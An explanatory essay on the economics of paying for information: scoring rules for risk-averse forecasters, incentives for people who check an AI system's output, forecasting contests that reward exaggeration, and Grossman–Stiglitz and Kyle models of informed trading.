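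A risk-averse forecaster can gain much more from looking at the images under one version of the rule than under the other. Suppose the images will either rule out rain or raise its chance to 40%, with equal probability. A risk-neutral forecaster gains 12.5 from looking under either version. At θ = 0.03, looking is worth 22.8 under the rule in the table and 5.3 under the less generous version, even after the principal adjusts its payments for risk aversion. Under the rule in the table, a forecaster who hasn't looked risks losing a payment he would probably have received, and looking reduces that risk. Under the less generous version, he can play safe without looking, and what he sees in the images may lead him to gamble.

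The rule in the table gives the stronger incentive, but it pays the forecaster about 82 on average, compared with 25 under the other rule. Liu and Saona look for the rule that makes the agent willing to bear the highest cost of research, and they assume the principal doesn't mind how much she pays within the limits. A principal who also wants to save money might choose a different rule.

She must also know θ. Liu and Saona show that a rule that is proper for every degree of risk aversion can do little more than pay one fixed amount if the outcome the agent called more likely occurs and a smaller one if it doesn't. A few rules that also treat reports of complete certainty differently are proper too. Under any of these rules, she can't learn whether he believes the probability is 0.6 or 0.9.

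### Paying in lottery tickets

The principal does not need to know θ if the score determines the agent's chance of winning a fixed prize. Liu and Saona credit the economist Nicolas Lambert with showing in 2011 that randomising over fixed prizes can elicit exact probabilities from agents with very different attitudes to risk.

Suppose the forecaster's quadratic score is the percentage chance that he wins 100. If he believes the event's probability is 0.75, he has an 81.25% chance of winning when he reports 0.75 and a 75% chance when he reports 0.5. Neither report guarantees a payment. As long as he prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one, he will report what he believes.

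Lottery tickets also give him a stronger incentive to study. Looking at the images raises his chance of winning by 6.25 percentage points. At θ = 0.03, that increase is worth 7.7 to him, nearly three times his gain from looking when the same rule pays money. He gains the same amount under the corrected quadratic rule, because each corrected payment equals the value he places on the matching lottery ticket. Liu and Saona note the same relation between lotteries and their best rule.

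The organiser pays more when she doesn't know θ. The lottery costs her 81.25 on average, compared with 59.8 for the corrected payments in money, because the forecaster bears the extra risk of the draw. She still needs to know θ to predict whether he will study. A larger prize helps only up to a point. At θ = 0.03, the images are never worth more than 9.6 to him under this lottery, however large the prize, so if they cost him 10, he will go without them and honestly report that he doesn't know.

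### When caution saves the principal money

With a simple bet on the weather and no fines, a risk-averse forecaster can cost the organiser less than one who doesn't mind risk. Whitmeyer and Zhang found the opposite for an investor who could fine her analyst. There, a risk-averse analyst always cost more, since he wanted compensation for uncertain pay. The next table shows the organiser's average payment when she sets the bet just high enough to make the forecaster study.

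| Forecaster | Cost of study | Average pay with fines | Average pay without fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| θ = 0.03 | 10 | 14.8 | 28.7 |
| Risk-neutral | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| θ = 0.03 | 20 | 52.8 | 74.2 |

Without fines, a forecaster who guesses has an even chance of earning nothing. Studying halves that chance, and a risk-averse forecaster values the extra safety. If studying costs him 10, a bonus of 38.3 is enough to make him do it, compared with 40 for a risk-neutral forecaster. The saving disappears when studying costs more than about 14, because a much larger bonus is worth little more to him than a moderate one. If it costs more than about 23, no bonus will make him study.

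Lindbeck and Weibull (2017), in *Delegation of Investment Decisions, and Optimal Remuneration of Agents*, report a much larger benefit to the principal. Their agent studies a project and then decides whether to invest on the principal's behalf. The principal sees only whether he invested and, if he did, what the project returned. She can't fine him, so the most she can do after a bad investment is pay him nothing. This deters him from investing badly only if she pays him a reasonable salary when he doesn't invest, but raising that salary makes investing less attractive to him.

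In one of Lindbeck and Weibull's numerical examples, a project costs 1. It loses the whole investment with probability 1/2, earns a profit of 0.5 with probability 3/7, and earns a profit of 4 with probability 1/14, so investing without further information earns nothing on average. The principal is left with 0.265 if the agent is risk-neutral and 0.395 if the agent is risk-averse with logarithmic utility. Lindbeck and Weibull explain that losing income hurts a risk-averse agent more, so threatening to withhold pay is more effective.

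Much of this increase probably arises because they hold the cost of information fixed in units of utility when they compare the two agents. At the agent's usual pay of about 0.1, an extra unit of money is worth about ten times as much to the logarithmic agent as to the risk-neutral one, so his information costs about a tenth as much in money. Their other figures imply that a risk-neutral agent whose information cost a fifth as much would leave the principal with at least 0.378. Under logarithmic utility, zero pay is also infinitely bad, so the threat of withholding pay is as strong as an unlimited fine.

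Lindbeck and Weibull add that a principal who can't fine an agent can often fire him. If dismissal would damage his career, it may be a stronger threat than withholding his pay.

### Does higher pay buy better judgement?

All these calculations assume that an expert who works harder will know more. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether very high stakes reduce well-known reasoning errors. They ran the experiment in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer 1,236 university students more than a month's income.

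Each student first answered two questions for a flat payment, then two of a different kind for a possible bonus. The researchers randomly set the bonus at $1.30 in some sessions and $130 in others. Some questions had a tempting wrong answer, and some required students to combine a test result with the rarity of a disease. Others asked which cards they had to turn over to check a rule, or asked for an estimate after showing them an irrelevant number. The researchers paid the bonus for a correct or nearly correct answer. They decided against lottery-ticket scoring partly because of evidence that people understand simpler rules better.

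Students facing the higher stakes took 39% longer, but their answers hardly improved.

| Task | Correct with $1.30 at stake | Correct with $130 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | 48% |
| Rare events, stated as probabilities | 11% | 8% |
| Rare events, stated as counts | 25% | 33% |
| Checking a rule, abstract version | 19% | 14% |
| Checking a rule, familiar setting | 59% | 62% |

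Only the first difference was statistically significant, and in that case each additional correct answer cost about $310 in extra bonuses. The irrelevant number influenced the estimates equally at both levels of pay. Enke and colleagues had also asked 68 experimental economists and students of the subject for predictions. On average, they expected performance to be about a quarter better at the higher stakes than at the lower.

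Enke and colleagues conclude that the students mostly lacked the right way of looking at the problem, which extra time did not provide. Across the experiment, students who spent a minute longer on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. But they had nothing to look up or buy. A forecaster who can pay for another observation can improve accuracy more reliably than someone who can only think for longer.

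### Checking a system that is rarely wrong

Suppose a company pays someone to check the output of an AI system that is wrong 1% of the time. Each check catches any error and costs the checker $2 in time and attention. Since skipping a check lets an error through only one time in a hundred, he will check only if a missed error costs him at least $200. If the system improves until it is wrong 0.1% of the time, the minimum rises to $2,000.

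The company should want these checks only if a missed error costs it more than $200. Even then, few employees can pay such fines. The company could instead pay $200 for every item that turns out to be correct. The employee would have the same reason to check, but he would earn $200 per item for $2 worth of work.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human–AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they find that a company may rationally delay adopting a better system, rely on it without any checks, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the average payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p as the system's error rate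 p falls. They also prove that more complicated rules don't remove the problem as long as pay depends only on which outputs are correct.

Such rules can make it much cheaper, however. Suppose the company pays for a batch of 100 items only if all of them are correct. At an error rate of 1%, that happens 37% of the time even if the checker examines nothing. A payment of about $315 per batch, or $3.15 per item instead of $200, is then enough to make the checker examine every item. If the error rate fell to one in 10,000, the same batch would need a payment of about $20,000. The company could use larger batches, but the checker would then lose the pay for thousands of checks after missing a single error.

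The company could also pay the checker $200 for each error he finds, which comes to only $2 per check on average. Someone would have to confirm each error he reports, because otherwise he could invent them. This scheme suits a checker who doesn't mind risk, but if his risk aversion is θ = 0.03 per dollar, no reward would make him check for errors this rare. A fine for missed errors would need to be only about $66, because he can avoid the risk entirely by checking.

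Yin and colleagues propose that the company plant errors in a small share of the system's answers and pay the checker a bonus for each one he corrects. If 5% of items contain a planted error, a $40 bonus makes a $2 check worthwhile for a risk-neutral checker, however accurate the system otherwise is. The company knows the right answers to those items, so it can verify his corrections. The planted errors must look like the system's real mistakes, or he will learn to recognise them. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that people have caught before.

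It also helps if people can tell where the system is likely to fail. If all the errors fell in a recognisable tenth of the items, the error rate there would be 10%. A penalty of $20 would then be enough, and the checker could ignore the rest. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports that Cachon regards knowing when to step in as a skill in its own right. The same article describes a study by Alex Moehring and colleagues in which radiologists with an AI tool did no better on average than those without it, although the tool alone outperformed about three quarters of them. The radiologists responded to its predictions but gave them too little weight, and they overlooked that the tool often used the same information they did. It is not clear that higher pay for effort would have corrected these mistakes.

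A checker's effort also depends on how often he thinks the system is wrong. If he believes the error rate is 0.1% when it is 1%, a $200 penalty will not persuade him to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports a small experiment on this kind of mistake, with an AI model as the checker. The model reviewed short briefs, each containing nine figures, that another AI had drafted from company filings. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

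## Forecasting contests with a fixed prize

An organiser with a fixed budget can hold a contest. She asks some questions, scores everyone's forecasts by a proper rule, and gives $1,000 to the contestant with the highest total. She pays $1,000 however many people enter and however hard they work. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) adds that one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is cheaper to hand out. Netflix once offered $1,000,000 for the best predictions of how users would rate films, and the website Kaggle runs many such contests for data scientists.

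A contestant for a single prize cares about his chance of having the highest score, not his average score, and honest forecasts may not maximize that chance.

### Why contestants exaggerate

Suppose two people forecast whether it will rain tomorrow. One believes the chance is 80% and expects his rival to report 90%. The table compares two reports he could make under the quadratic rule, 1 − (r − x)².

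| His report | Average score | He wins if | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | it stays dry | 20% |
| 95% | 0.82 | it rains | 80% |

Exaggerating lowers the contestant's average score slightly but quadruples his chance of winning. Even the best-informed contestant may have no chance if he is honest. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a 50% chance and three contestants report 10%, 50% and 90%. The contestant who correctly reports 50% loses whether or not the event happens.

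A contest like this can still reward research. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely at first, and satellite images will move a contestant's estimate to 25% or 75%. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar et al., 2024) solves the one-question contest between an informed contestant and an uninformed one. Both report either 0% or 100%. The informed contestant picks the likelier outcome and the other guesses, so the informed one wins 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. With a $1,000 prize, looking at the images is worth $125 to him. However, the organiser can learn only which outcome is likelier from the forecasts, not its probability.

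The reward for research shrinks as more people enter and more of them do it. With 100 contestants and ties broken at random, the first to look at the images gains about $5. Once half of them have looked, the rest gain nothing by looking. About 75 contestants are then backing the likelier outcome and 25 the other. The likelier outcome is three times as probable, but three times as many contestants have picked it, so an informed choice is no more likely to win the prize than a guess.

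### Forecasts that move apart

When the question has a numerical answer, contestants exaggerate by moving away from the common view. In Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), *The strategy of professional forecasting*, a large number of forecasters share a public expectation, and each also has some private evidence. The prize goes to whoever comes closest to the truth. If the public information has precision ν and the private evidence has precision τ, an honest forecaster gives the private evidence a weight of τ/(τ + ν). In the contest's equilibrium, the weight is higher:

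(√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν.

Suppose everyone expects economic growth of 2%, and one forecaster has private evidence that points to 4%. If both kinds of information are equally precise, his honest forecast is 3%, but in the contest he says 3.24%. If his evidence is only a sixth as precise as the public information, he should give it a weight of 14%, but he gives it 33%.

A forecaster's chance of being right peaks at his honest forecast, so a small move away from it barely lowers that chance. But fewer rivals make forecasts far from the public expectation, so by moving further from it he would share the prize with fewer people. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that readers who understood the contest could work out what each forecaster really believed. They also cite studies of professional forecasts in which unusually high forecasts tended to prove too high, as the contest model predicts. A forecaster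 who mainly wants to look talented is instead tempted to move towards the public expectation, if readers take him at his word.

### More questions do not always help

Monroe and colleagues show that a contestant who is far better informed than his rivals can gain by misreporting his forecasts, even in a contest with many questions, where luck matters less and many people assume that contestants will be honest. Suppose he knows which outcome of each of 32 events has a 90% chance, while his rivals know nothing and say 50% every time. If he honestly reports 90%, he wins as long as at least 23 of the more likely outcomes occur, and he loses about one contest in 1,200. If he hedges by reporting 70%, he needs only 20 and loses about one in 180,000. Hedging raises his chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it puts every forecast the organiser receives from him off by 20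 points. He would still have an incentive to hedge with any larger number of events.

Contestants who are far behind exaggerate their forecasts, because they can win only with a lucky gamble. Monroe and colleagues prove that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are closely matched and sufficiently unsure of each other's forecasts. They expect even good contestants to exaggerate when there are more than two of them, because each has to beat the best of the others. They conjecture that the best forecaster will still usually win if there are enough questions, but warn that this may change if contestants spend time on strategy instead of on their forecasts.

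### Contestants who forecast their rivals

Kaggle runs an annual contest on the US college basketball tournament, in which contestants give a win probability for every possible pairing of teams. Andrew Landgraf, a statistician, won in 2017 against more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. Witkowski and colleagues quote him on his method: "I searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". He built one model of the games and another of what competitors would submit, then looked for the entries that would do best against those submissions.

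The blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017) reproduces some of Landgraf's figures. In 10,000 simulations of the tournament and the rival entries, honest probabilities gave an estimated 15% chance of finishing in the top five, which won prizes. The optimised submission gave 25%, though some of the increase may have come from using both of the entries each contestant was allowed. Witkowski and colleagues point out that such strategies give the organiser distorted forecasts and lead contestants to spend effort predicting one another that they could have spent predicting the events.

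Like Landgraf, Arfa (2015) noticed that gambling can improve a contestant's chance of winning. Arfa, who finished 79th of 341 teams in an earlier edition, advised contestants to "gamble more" by changing a few predictions by hand. Most of the top and bottom teams had done this. Luck matters a lot even without such gambles. In simulations of the 2014 contest, which had 433 entries, an entry with the exact probability of every game had at most a 50% chance of finishing in the top ten. The field has since grown to 3,485 entries, according to LaRock's *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st* (2026).

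Forecasters on public platforms have described other problems. A contestant who explains his reasoning helps his rivals, so he has a reason to keep it to himself or even to mislead them. If the ranking uses average scores and contestants choose their questions, they do best by picking predictable events, which bring higher scores. Contestants can also copy the published crowd forecast without doing any research.

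### A lottery that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly best if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. There are infinitely many possible reports but only finitely many ways to choose a winner, so some changes to a report don't affect who wins. They therefore add a lottery to the choice of winner.

1. The organiser scores every forecast by a strictly proper rule with scores between 0 and 1, such as the quadratic rule.
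2. She subtracts from each contestant's score the average score of the others.
3. She gives contestant i the following chance of winning, where Sᵢ is his score:

   fᵢ = 1/n + (1/n) × (Sᵢ − average score of the others).

4. She draws the winner at random with these chances.

The chances add up to 1 because the differences cancel out. A contestant's report affects his chance of winning only through his own score, so he does best by reporting honestly, which maximises his average score. In the rain example, the contestant who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if he reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if he reports 95%. As with payment in lottery tickets, his attitude to risk doesn't matter.

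With many questions, the organiser holds a separate lottery for each and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honest reporting is still strictly best if learning the outcome of one question would not change contestants' beliefs about the others. If the outcomes really are independent, the chance that the most accurate contestant wins the prize approaches 1 as the number of questions grows.

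A contest may need a great many questions to select an accurate forecaster. With n contestants, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2/n chance of winning any one lottery, twice the average. With 100 contestants, the original proof needed about a million questions to guarantee a winner whose accuracy was within 0.1 of the best. Frongillo and colleagues improved this guarantee and showed that the number of questions needed grows slightly faster than the number of contestants. The 2017 basketball contest had 442 contestants and only 2,278 possible pairings of teams, most of which were never played.

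### What the lottery pays for research

Under the quadratic rule, the satellite images raise a contestant's average score by 0.0625. In a lottery with 100 contestants, this raises his chance of winning by 0.0625/100. If the prize is $1,000, the research is worth

$1,000 × 0.0625 / 100 ≈ $0.63.

The lottery in effect gives each contestant a $10 share of the prize, adjusted by his score relative to the others'. A contestant who does no research while everyone else does still expects $9.38. If an evening with the images costs a contestant $10, the organiser needs a prize of $16,000 to make the research worthwhile. If she didn't need exact probabilities, she could use a V-shaped rule, which would raise the gain from research to 0.25 and cut the required prize to $4,000.

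The research is worth $31.25 with two contestants, $6.25 with ten and about six cents with a thousand. An organiser who wants research should therefore limit the number of entrants. The reward for research on a single question doesn't depend on how many rivals have also done it, although it does in the ordinary contest.

Adding questions raises the total reward, but by much less than it raises the work. Frongillo and colleagues propose a different lottery, in which a contestant's chance of winning is proportional to e^(η × total score). Honest reporting is only approximately optimal, but for small η no sensible report differs from the contestant's belief by more than 4η. The number of questions needed to find a good forecaster grows only with the logarithm of the number of contestants. The table shows what a contestant gains by researching every question when his 99 rivals research none,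 with a prize of $1,000 and η of 0.01. At that η, his reports stay within four percentage points of his beliefs.

| Questions | Separate lotteries | Single lottery with exponential weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.63 | less than $0.01 |
| 100 | about $2 | $0.64 |
| 10,000 | about $30 | about $830 |

Neither lottery pays enough for research in a contest of ordinary length. If the prize went to the highest total, a contestant who researched 100 questions would almost certainly beat 99 rivals who said 50% every time, so his research would be worth nearly $990. This helps explain why organisers keep awarding the prize to the highest total even though doing so rewards exaggeration.

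### How organisers share out prizes now

The forecasting website Metaculus divides its prize money among many contestants. Under its *Scores FAQ*, a contestant's Peer score on a question is 100 times the difference between his logarithmic score and the other contestants' average. His share of the prize money is proportional to the square of his total Peer score, and he gets nothing if the total is negative.

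Metaculus considered making prizes proportional to total scores, but Sylvain reports in *New Tournament Scoring* that this would have given everyone a very small share in past tournaments. Squaring the scores would have given the best forecaster 21% of the money on average and the top ten 73%, whereas the previous system gave the best forecaster 41% and the top ten 61%. Sylvain writes in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* that a single user had won over 90% in some tournaments, which discouraged anyone who fell behind early.

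In that post's example, five forecasters compete for $1,000 over 30 questions. The best forecaster averages 40 points per question and wins $762. An equally good forecaster who joins halfway through wins $190, and a third who averages 10 points wins $48. The other two have negative totals and win nothing. Doing twice as much good work therefore earns about four times as much, so the system gives the strongest incentives to people who are already doing well.

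Squaring also restores some of the incentive to gamble. The average of a squared total equals the square of the average total plus the variance, so a contestant can gain by making his score more variable. As the number of independent questions increases, the squared average grows with the square of that number and the variance only in proportion to it, so gambling matters less. Metaculus calls the system "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions, and it usually gives less weight to closely related ones. It also pays no prizes below $50, which gives a contestant who is heading for $40 a reason to gamble.

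Unanswered questions score zero, so a contestant who expects to beat the average gives up expected points by skipping hard questions. Metaculus hides the crowd forecast at the start of many tournament questions to discourage copying. It also required every bot in its Spring 2026 tournament for forecasting bots, which had a $58,000 prize pool, to publish its reasoning with each forecast. Bot makers had to share their code or a description of it. Each could enter only one bot for prizes, so they couldn't spread gambles over several entries.

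A contest's timing also affects when people do research. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) had a $10,000 prize pool and counted only the forecasts standing on January 17 towards the prizes. The organisers encouraged contestants to keep updating them for the rest of the year, but offered no prize money for it.

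## A stock market whose prices reveal what traders know

Contestants do research to win an organiser's prize, whereas a stock trader can profit from research by buying shares that are worth more than their price. Nobody hires him to do it and he keeps whatever it earns, so moral hazard doesn't arise. The problem is that his trades help set the price, which everyone else can see for free.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and some traders pay to learn that they are worth $110. These traders buy, and the price rises. If it rises all the way to $110, people who paid nothing know as much as people who paid, so nobody has a reason to pay. But if nobody pays, the price has nothing to reveal, and research becomes profitable again. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, set out this paradox and avoided it with a model in which something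 besides research moves the price, so the price reveals only part of what the informed traders know.

### The Grossman–Stiglitz model

Traders can hold cash or shares. (Grossman and Stiglitz let cash earn interest, which the formulas here leave out.) Each share will pay

u = s + e,

where s is a signal that any trader can learn by paying c, and e is a part of the payoff that nobody can learn. The two are independent and follow normal distributions. All traders have exponential utility with the same risk aversion a, the quantity written as θ in the section on risk-averse experts.

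A trader who has paid knows s, so only e is uncertain for him. At a price of P he buys

(s − P) / [a·Var(e)]

shares. He buys more if he expects a larger profit on each share, and fewer if he dislikes risk more or the payoff is harder to predict. A trader who hasn't paid follows the same formula, but with what he can infer from the price:

(E[u|P] − P) / [a·Var(u|P)].

The number of shares for sale per trader, x, is random, and the uninformed traders can't observe it. Some owners may be selling because they need cash, for example. If a fraction λ of traders have paid for the signal, the price settles where the two groups together want to hold exactly x shares per trader. Grossman and Stiglitz show that anyone who watches this price learns the value of

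w = s − [a·Var(e)/λ](x − x̄),

where x̄ is the average supply. This is the signal plus noise. When the price is high, an uninformed trader can't tell whether the informed traders have good news or few shares are for sale.

Suppose s and e each have a standard deviation of $10, supply has a standard deviation of 4 shares per trader, a is 0.01 per dollar and the signal costs $20. An informed trader buys one share for every dollar by which s exceeds the price. If half the traders are informed and supply is 4 shares per trader below average, the uninformed see the same price as they would if supply were average and the signal were $8 higher. A change in supply misleads the uninformed less when more traders are informed.

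### When paying and not paying are equally good

With exponential utility, a trader wants the average of e^(−az) to be as small as possible, where z is the money he ends up with. For an informed trader who sees s and trades at P, trading multiplies this average by exp[−(s − P)²/(2Var(e))]. Before he buys the signal, he has to average that factor over the values s might take, given the price. For normal distributions the result is

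√[Var(u|s)/Var(u|P)] × exp[−(E[u|P] − P)²/(2Var(u|P))].

The second factor is what an uninformed trader gets from trading at the same price. So the signal improves a trader's position by the square root, and paying for it worsens his position by a factor of e^(ac). Paying and not paying are equally good when the two cancel:

Var(u|P) / Var(u|s) = e^(2ac).

In the example ac is 0.2, and e^0.4 is about 1.49. The price must therefore leave about 49% more variance in the payoff than the signal does. A trader with no information faces a variance of 200, and one who knows the signal faces 100. In equilibrium, a trader who sees only the price faces 149. If the price revealed more than that, some traders would stop buying the signal, and if it revealed less, more would start.

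The signal is worth (1/2a) ln[Var(u|P)/Var(u|s)] in money to each trader. Half of that logarithm is the mutual information between the signal and the payoff once the price is known, so the trader values information at a constant rate of 1/a per unit. A forecaster paid by the logarithmic rule also earns a constant rate, but the principal sets that rate, while the trader's depends on how much he is willing to bet on what he knows.

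The next table shows how many traders buy the signal when one feature of the example changes.

| Case | Traders who buy the signal | Share of the signal's variance that the price reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 41% | 51% |
| Signal costs $10 | 75% | 78% |
| Signal accounts for 90% of the payoff's variance, up from 50% | 25% | 95% |
| Signal accounts for 99% of it | 8% | 99.5% |
| Supply varies half as much | 20% | 51% |

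When the signal costs less, more traders buy it and the stock price becomes more informative. Every trader buys the signal if it costs less than about $6.50, and nobody does if it costs more than about $34.70, which is what it would be worth to the first buyer.

A better signal has two opposite effects on the number of traders who buy it. It is worth more to its owner, but he also trades on it more aggressively, so the price reveals more of it to traders who didn't buy it. The share of traders who buy the signal peaks at 42%, when the signal accounts for about 57% of the payoff's variance. The share then falls towards zero as the signal approaches certainty, because a few very confident traders are enough to move the price almost all the way to the value the signal implies.

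When supply is less noisy, fewer traders buy the signal, and the price stays exactly as informative as before. The equilibrium condition contains no term for noise, so the number of buyers has to fall until the condition holds again. If supply didn't vary at all, no number of buyers would satisfy the condition. With even a few buyers, the price would reveal the signal completely, and each of them would do better to stop paying for it. If nobody bought the signal, it would be worth $34.70 and cost $20, so a trader would gain by buying it.

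Grossman and Stiglitz add that trading would nearly stop before that point. As noise shrinks, traders' beliefs become nearly identical and they have little reason to trade, so a market that costs anything to run may close. Opening new markets can also remove the noise. If an exchange added a bet that pays $1 when the share does better than average, uninformed traders could compare the two prices to separate the signal from the variation in supply, and the paradox would return.

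Grossman and Stiglitz were arguing against the efficient-markets hypothesis, which holds that prices fully reflect all available information. Its supporters knew that free information was sufficient for this, and Grossman and Stiglitz showed that it is also necessary.

### Information spread over many traders

Everyone who pays in this model learns the same fact, but in real markets one trader talks to a company's customers while another reads its accounts. *The Aggregation of Information in Competitive Markets* (Hellwig, 1980) and *Information Aggregation in a Noisy Rational Expectations Economy* (1981) study prices that combine traders' separate evidence, so that a price can contain more information than any one trader has. *Information Acquisition in a Noisy Rational Expectations Economy* (Verrecchia, 1982) also lets each trader choose how much evidence to buy, and proves that an equilibrium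 exists. Traders who mind risk less buy more precise information because they can make more use of it.

These models are more realistic, but they still need noise. Suppose each unit of precision costs a trader k. He buys until his total precision, including what he already knew and what he learns from the price, reaches 1/(2ak). The less noise there is, the more of this total he gets from the price and the less he buys. Without noise, the price would combine the evidence of countless traders into complete knowledge even if each had bought very little, so nobody would pay for his own evidence.

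However, García and Urošević (2004) show that traders can keep buying information even as noise per trader tends to zero, provided that total noise grows with the market. In the earlier example, suppose the number of traders rises from 10,000 to a million while total noise rises tenfold, as it would if traders' contributions to it were independent. The proportion who buy the signal falls from 41% to 4%, but their number rises from about 4,100 to about 41,000.

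*On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) removes the noise and changes the traders' attitude to risk. With exponential utility, a trader's wealth has no effect on how many shares he buys. The paper instead assumes constant relative risk aversion, under which a trader who is twice as rich takes gambles twice as large. The price then combines the traders' signals imperfectly even without noise, so a signal keeps some value for its owner, and traders will buy it if it costs less than that value. The complete breakdown without noise therefore depends partly on the utility function that Grossman and Stiglitz chose for mathematical convenience.

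### Traders whose own orders move the price

All these traders take the price as given, although their orders jointly determine it. In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) modelled a trader who alone has learned what a share is worth and who knows that his buying will push the price up. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the total of all orders and set the price equal to the share's expected value given that total.

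Suppose the share's value has a standard deviation of $10 and the noise traders' total order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. In equilibrium, the informed trader orders 100 shares for every dollar by which the value exceeds the expected price, and each share ordered moves the price by half a cent. If the share is worth $10 more than expected, he orders 1,000 shares, pushes the price up by $5 on average and makes $5,000, which is also his average profit over all possible values. He does not order more because a larger order would raise the price he pays per share, so the price reflects only half of what he knows.

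If noise traders trade twice as much, the informed trader doubles his orders, his profit doubles, and the price stays equally informative. If trading runs continuously through the day, he spreads out his orders, and by the close the price reflects everything he knows. He still makes an average profit of $10,000, because he buys before the price fully reflects his information.

Kyle's formulas extend to several traders who have each paid to learn the same value.

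| Informed traders | Average profit of each, before the cost of research | Share of the original variance that the price leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | 50% |
| 2 | $2,357 | 33% |
| 3 | $1,443 | 25% |
| 4 | $1,000 | 20% |
| 5 | $745 | 17% |

If the research costs $900, four traders will do it and a fifth would lose money. The noise traders lose $4,000 on average, and $3,600 of that pays for the four traders' research. Three quarters of the research spending repeats what the first trader found out, though it brings the price closer to the share's value. A principal who could hire a single analyst and publish the report would avoid the duplication.

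Without noise traders, the informed trader in this model makes no profit, so the paradox remains. Kyle (1989), in *Informed Speculation with Imperfect Competition*, let many traders submit orders that depend on the price, with each trader allowing for how his own order moves it. Prices then stay partly uninformative even as noise trading vanishes, and traders will pay for information even if they don't mind risk. Lee and Kyle (2017), in *Information and Competition with Speculation and Hedging*, find that because traders allow for their own effect on the price, prices don't become fully informative even with infinitely many traders.

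*Equilibrium, Price Formation, and the Value of Private Information* (Jackson 1991) proves that traders can gain from costly research even when the price reveals everything they learn, if they don't take the price as given. In the original paradox, a buyer of information thinks he could stop paying and read the same facts from the price. But if his trades are large enough to affect the price, it reveals those facts only because he learned them and traded on them.

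In an auction, traders don't need to be large to profit from costly information, because they commit to their bids before they see the price. Milgrom (1981) models an auction in *Rational Expectations, Information Acquisition, and Competitive Bidding* where bidders pay for information and the final price reveals all of it. Jackson and Peck (1997) obtain a similar result in *Asymmetric Information in a Competitive Market Game*, with infinitely many traders, none of whom can influence the price, and no noise traders. In their model, informed traders earn just enough extra to cover the cost of their research. Sellers bear that cost, because average prices are lower when only some traders are informed than when all or none are.

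These replies suit a sealed-bid auction better than a modern exchange, where traders watch the price and revise their orders within moments. A small trader on an exchange can profit from research only until others infer it from the price. Large investors do seem to hold back as Kyle predicts. In *Institutional Ownership Concentration and Informational Efficiency*, Xiong, Yang and Zheng use mergers between active investors to show that when fewer of them own more of a company, they trade more cautiously and less information gets into prices.

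### Investors who share the cost of research

A fund manager can pay for research once and use it for thousands of clients. In *Efficiently Inefficient Markets for Assets and Asset Management*, Garleanu and Pedersen (2018) add such managers to the Grossman–Stiglitz model. Some managers pay for the signal and others only pretend to be informed, so an investor has to spend time and money to find an informed one. The investor and manager then bargain over the fee and split the gain from informed investing equally.

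In equilibrium an investor's search costs him as much as the fee, so an investor with $100,000 who pays a 1% fee spends $1,000 on the manager and the equivalent of another $1,000 on finding one. Garleanu and Pedersen assume a relative risk aversion of 3, which gives this investor an a of 0.00003 per dollar. With a cost of $2,000, the Grossman–Stiglitz condition gives ac = 0.06, so someone who sees only the price faces a standard deviation about 6% higher than someone who knows the signal.

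Garleanu and Pedersen offer this 6% as an answer to how inefficient markets are, but they derived it from the fee and the assumptions rather than measuring it from prices. A fee of 2% would imply 12%. Their model also suggests why such inefficiency is hard to detect. If uninformed investing earns a Sharpe ratio (average return above the safe rate, divided by its standard deviation) of 0.4, informed investing needs to earn only about 0.53.

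The model changes Grossman and Stiglitz's conclusion that expensive research means uninformative prices. If investors can find good managers cheaply, prices can become almost fully informative even when research is very expensive, because a few large funds spread the cost of research over many clients. In the model's numerical example, research costs 20 million, which an investor with 100,000 could not pay alone.

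The same paradox applies to choosing a fund manager. If investors could tell from a fund's size that its manager was informed, nobody would pay to investigate managers, and a fund's size would no longer reveal anything. Garleanu and Pedersen get around this with "noise allocators", who give their money to managers at random. Their model therefore needs two groups of people who trade or invest without good reason.

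### Laboratory markets for information

Sunder (1992), in *Market for Information*, set up laboratory markets in which participants could buy information about an asset's uncertain dividend before trading the asset. In one design, he auctioned the information to a fixed number of the highest bidders. As asset prices came to reveal the information, participants learned that they did not need to buy it, and their bids fell towards zero.

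In the other design, Sunder sold the information at a fixed price to anyone who wanted it. The number of buyers and how much the asset's price revealed then adjusted until buyers recovered what they had paid. Both results fit the theory. In the auction, the same number of people became informed however little they bid, so the asset's price kept revealing the information even after that information had become nearly worthless. With a fixed price, participants could respond to low profits by not buying, which is how the market in the Grossman–Stiglitz model reaches equilibrium.

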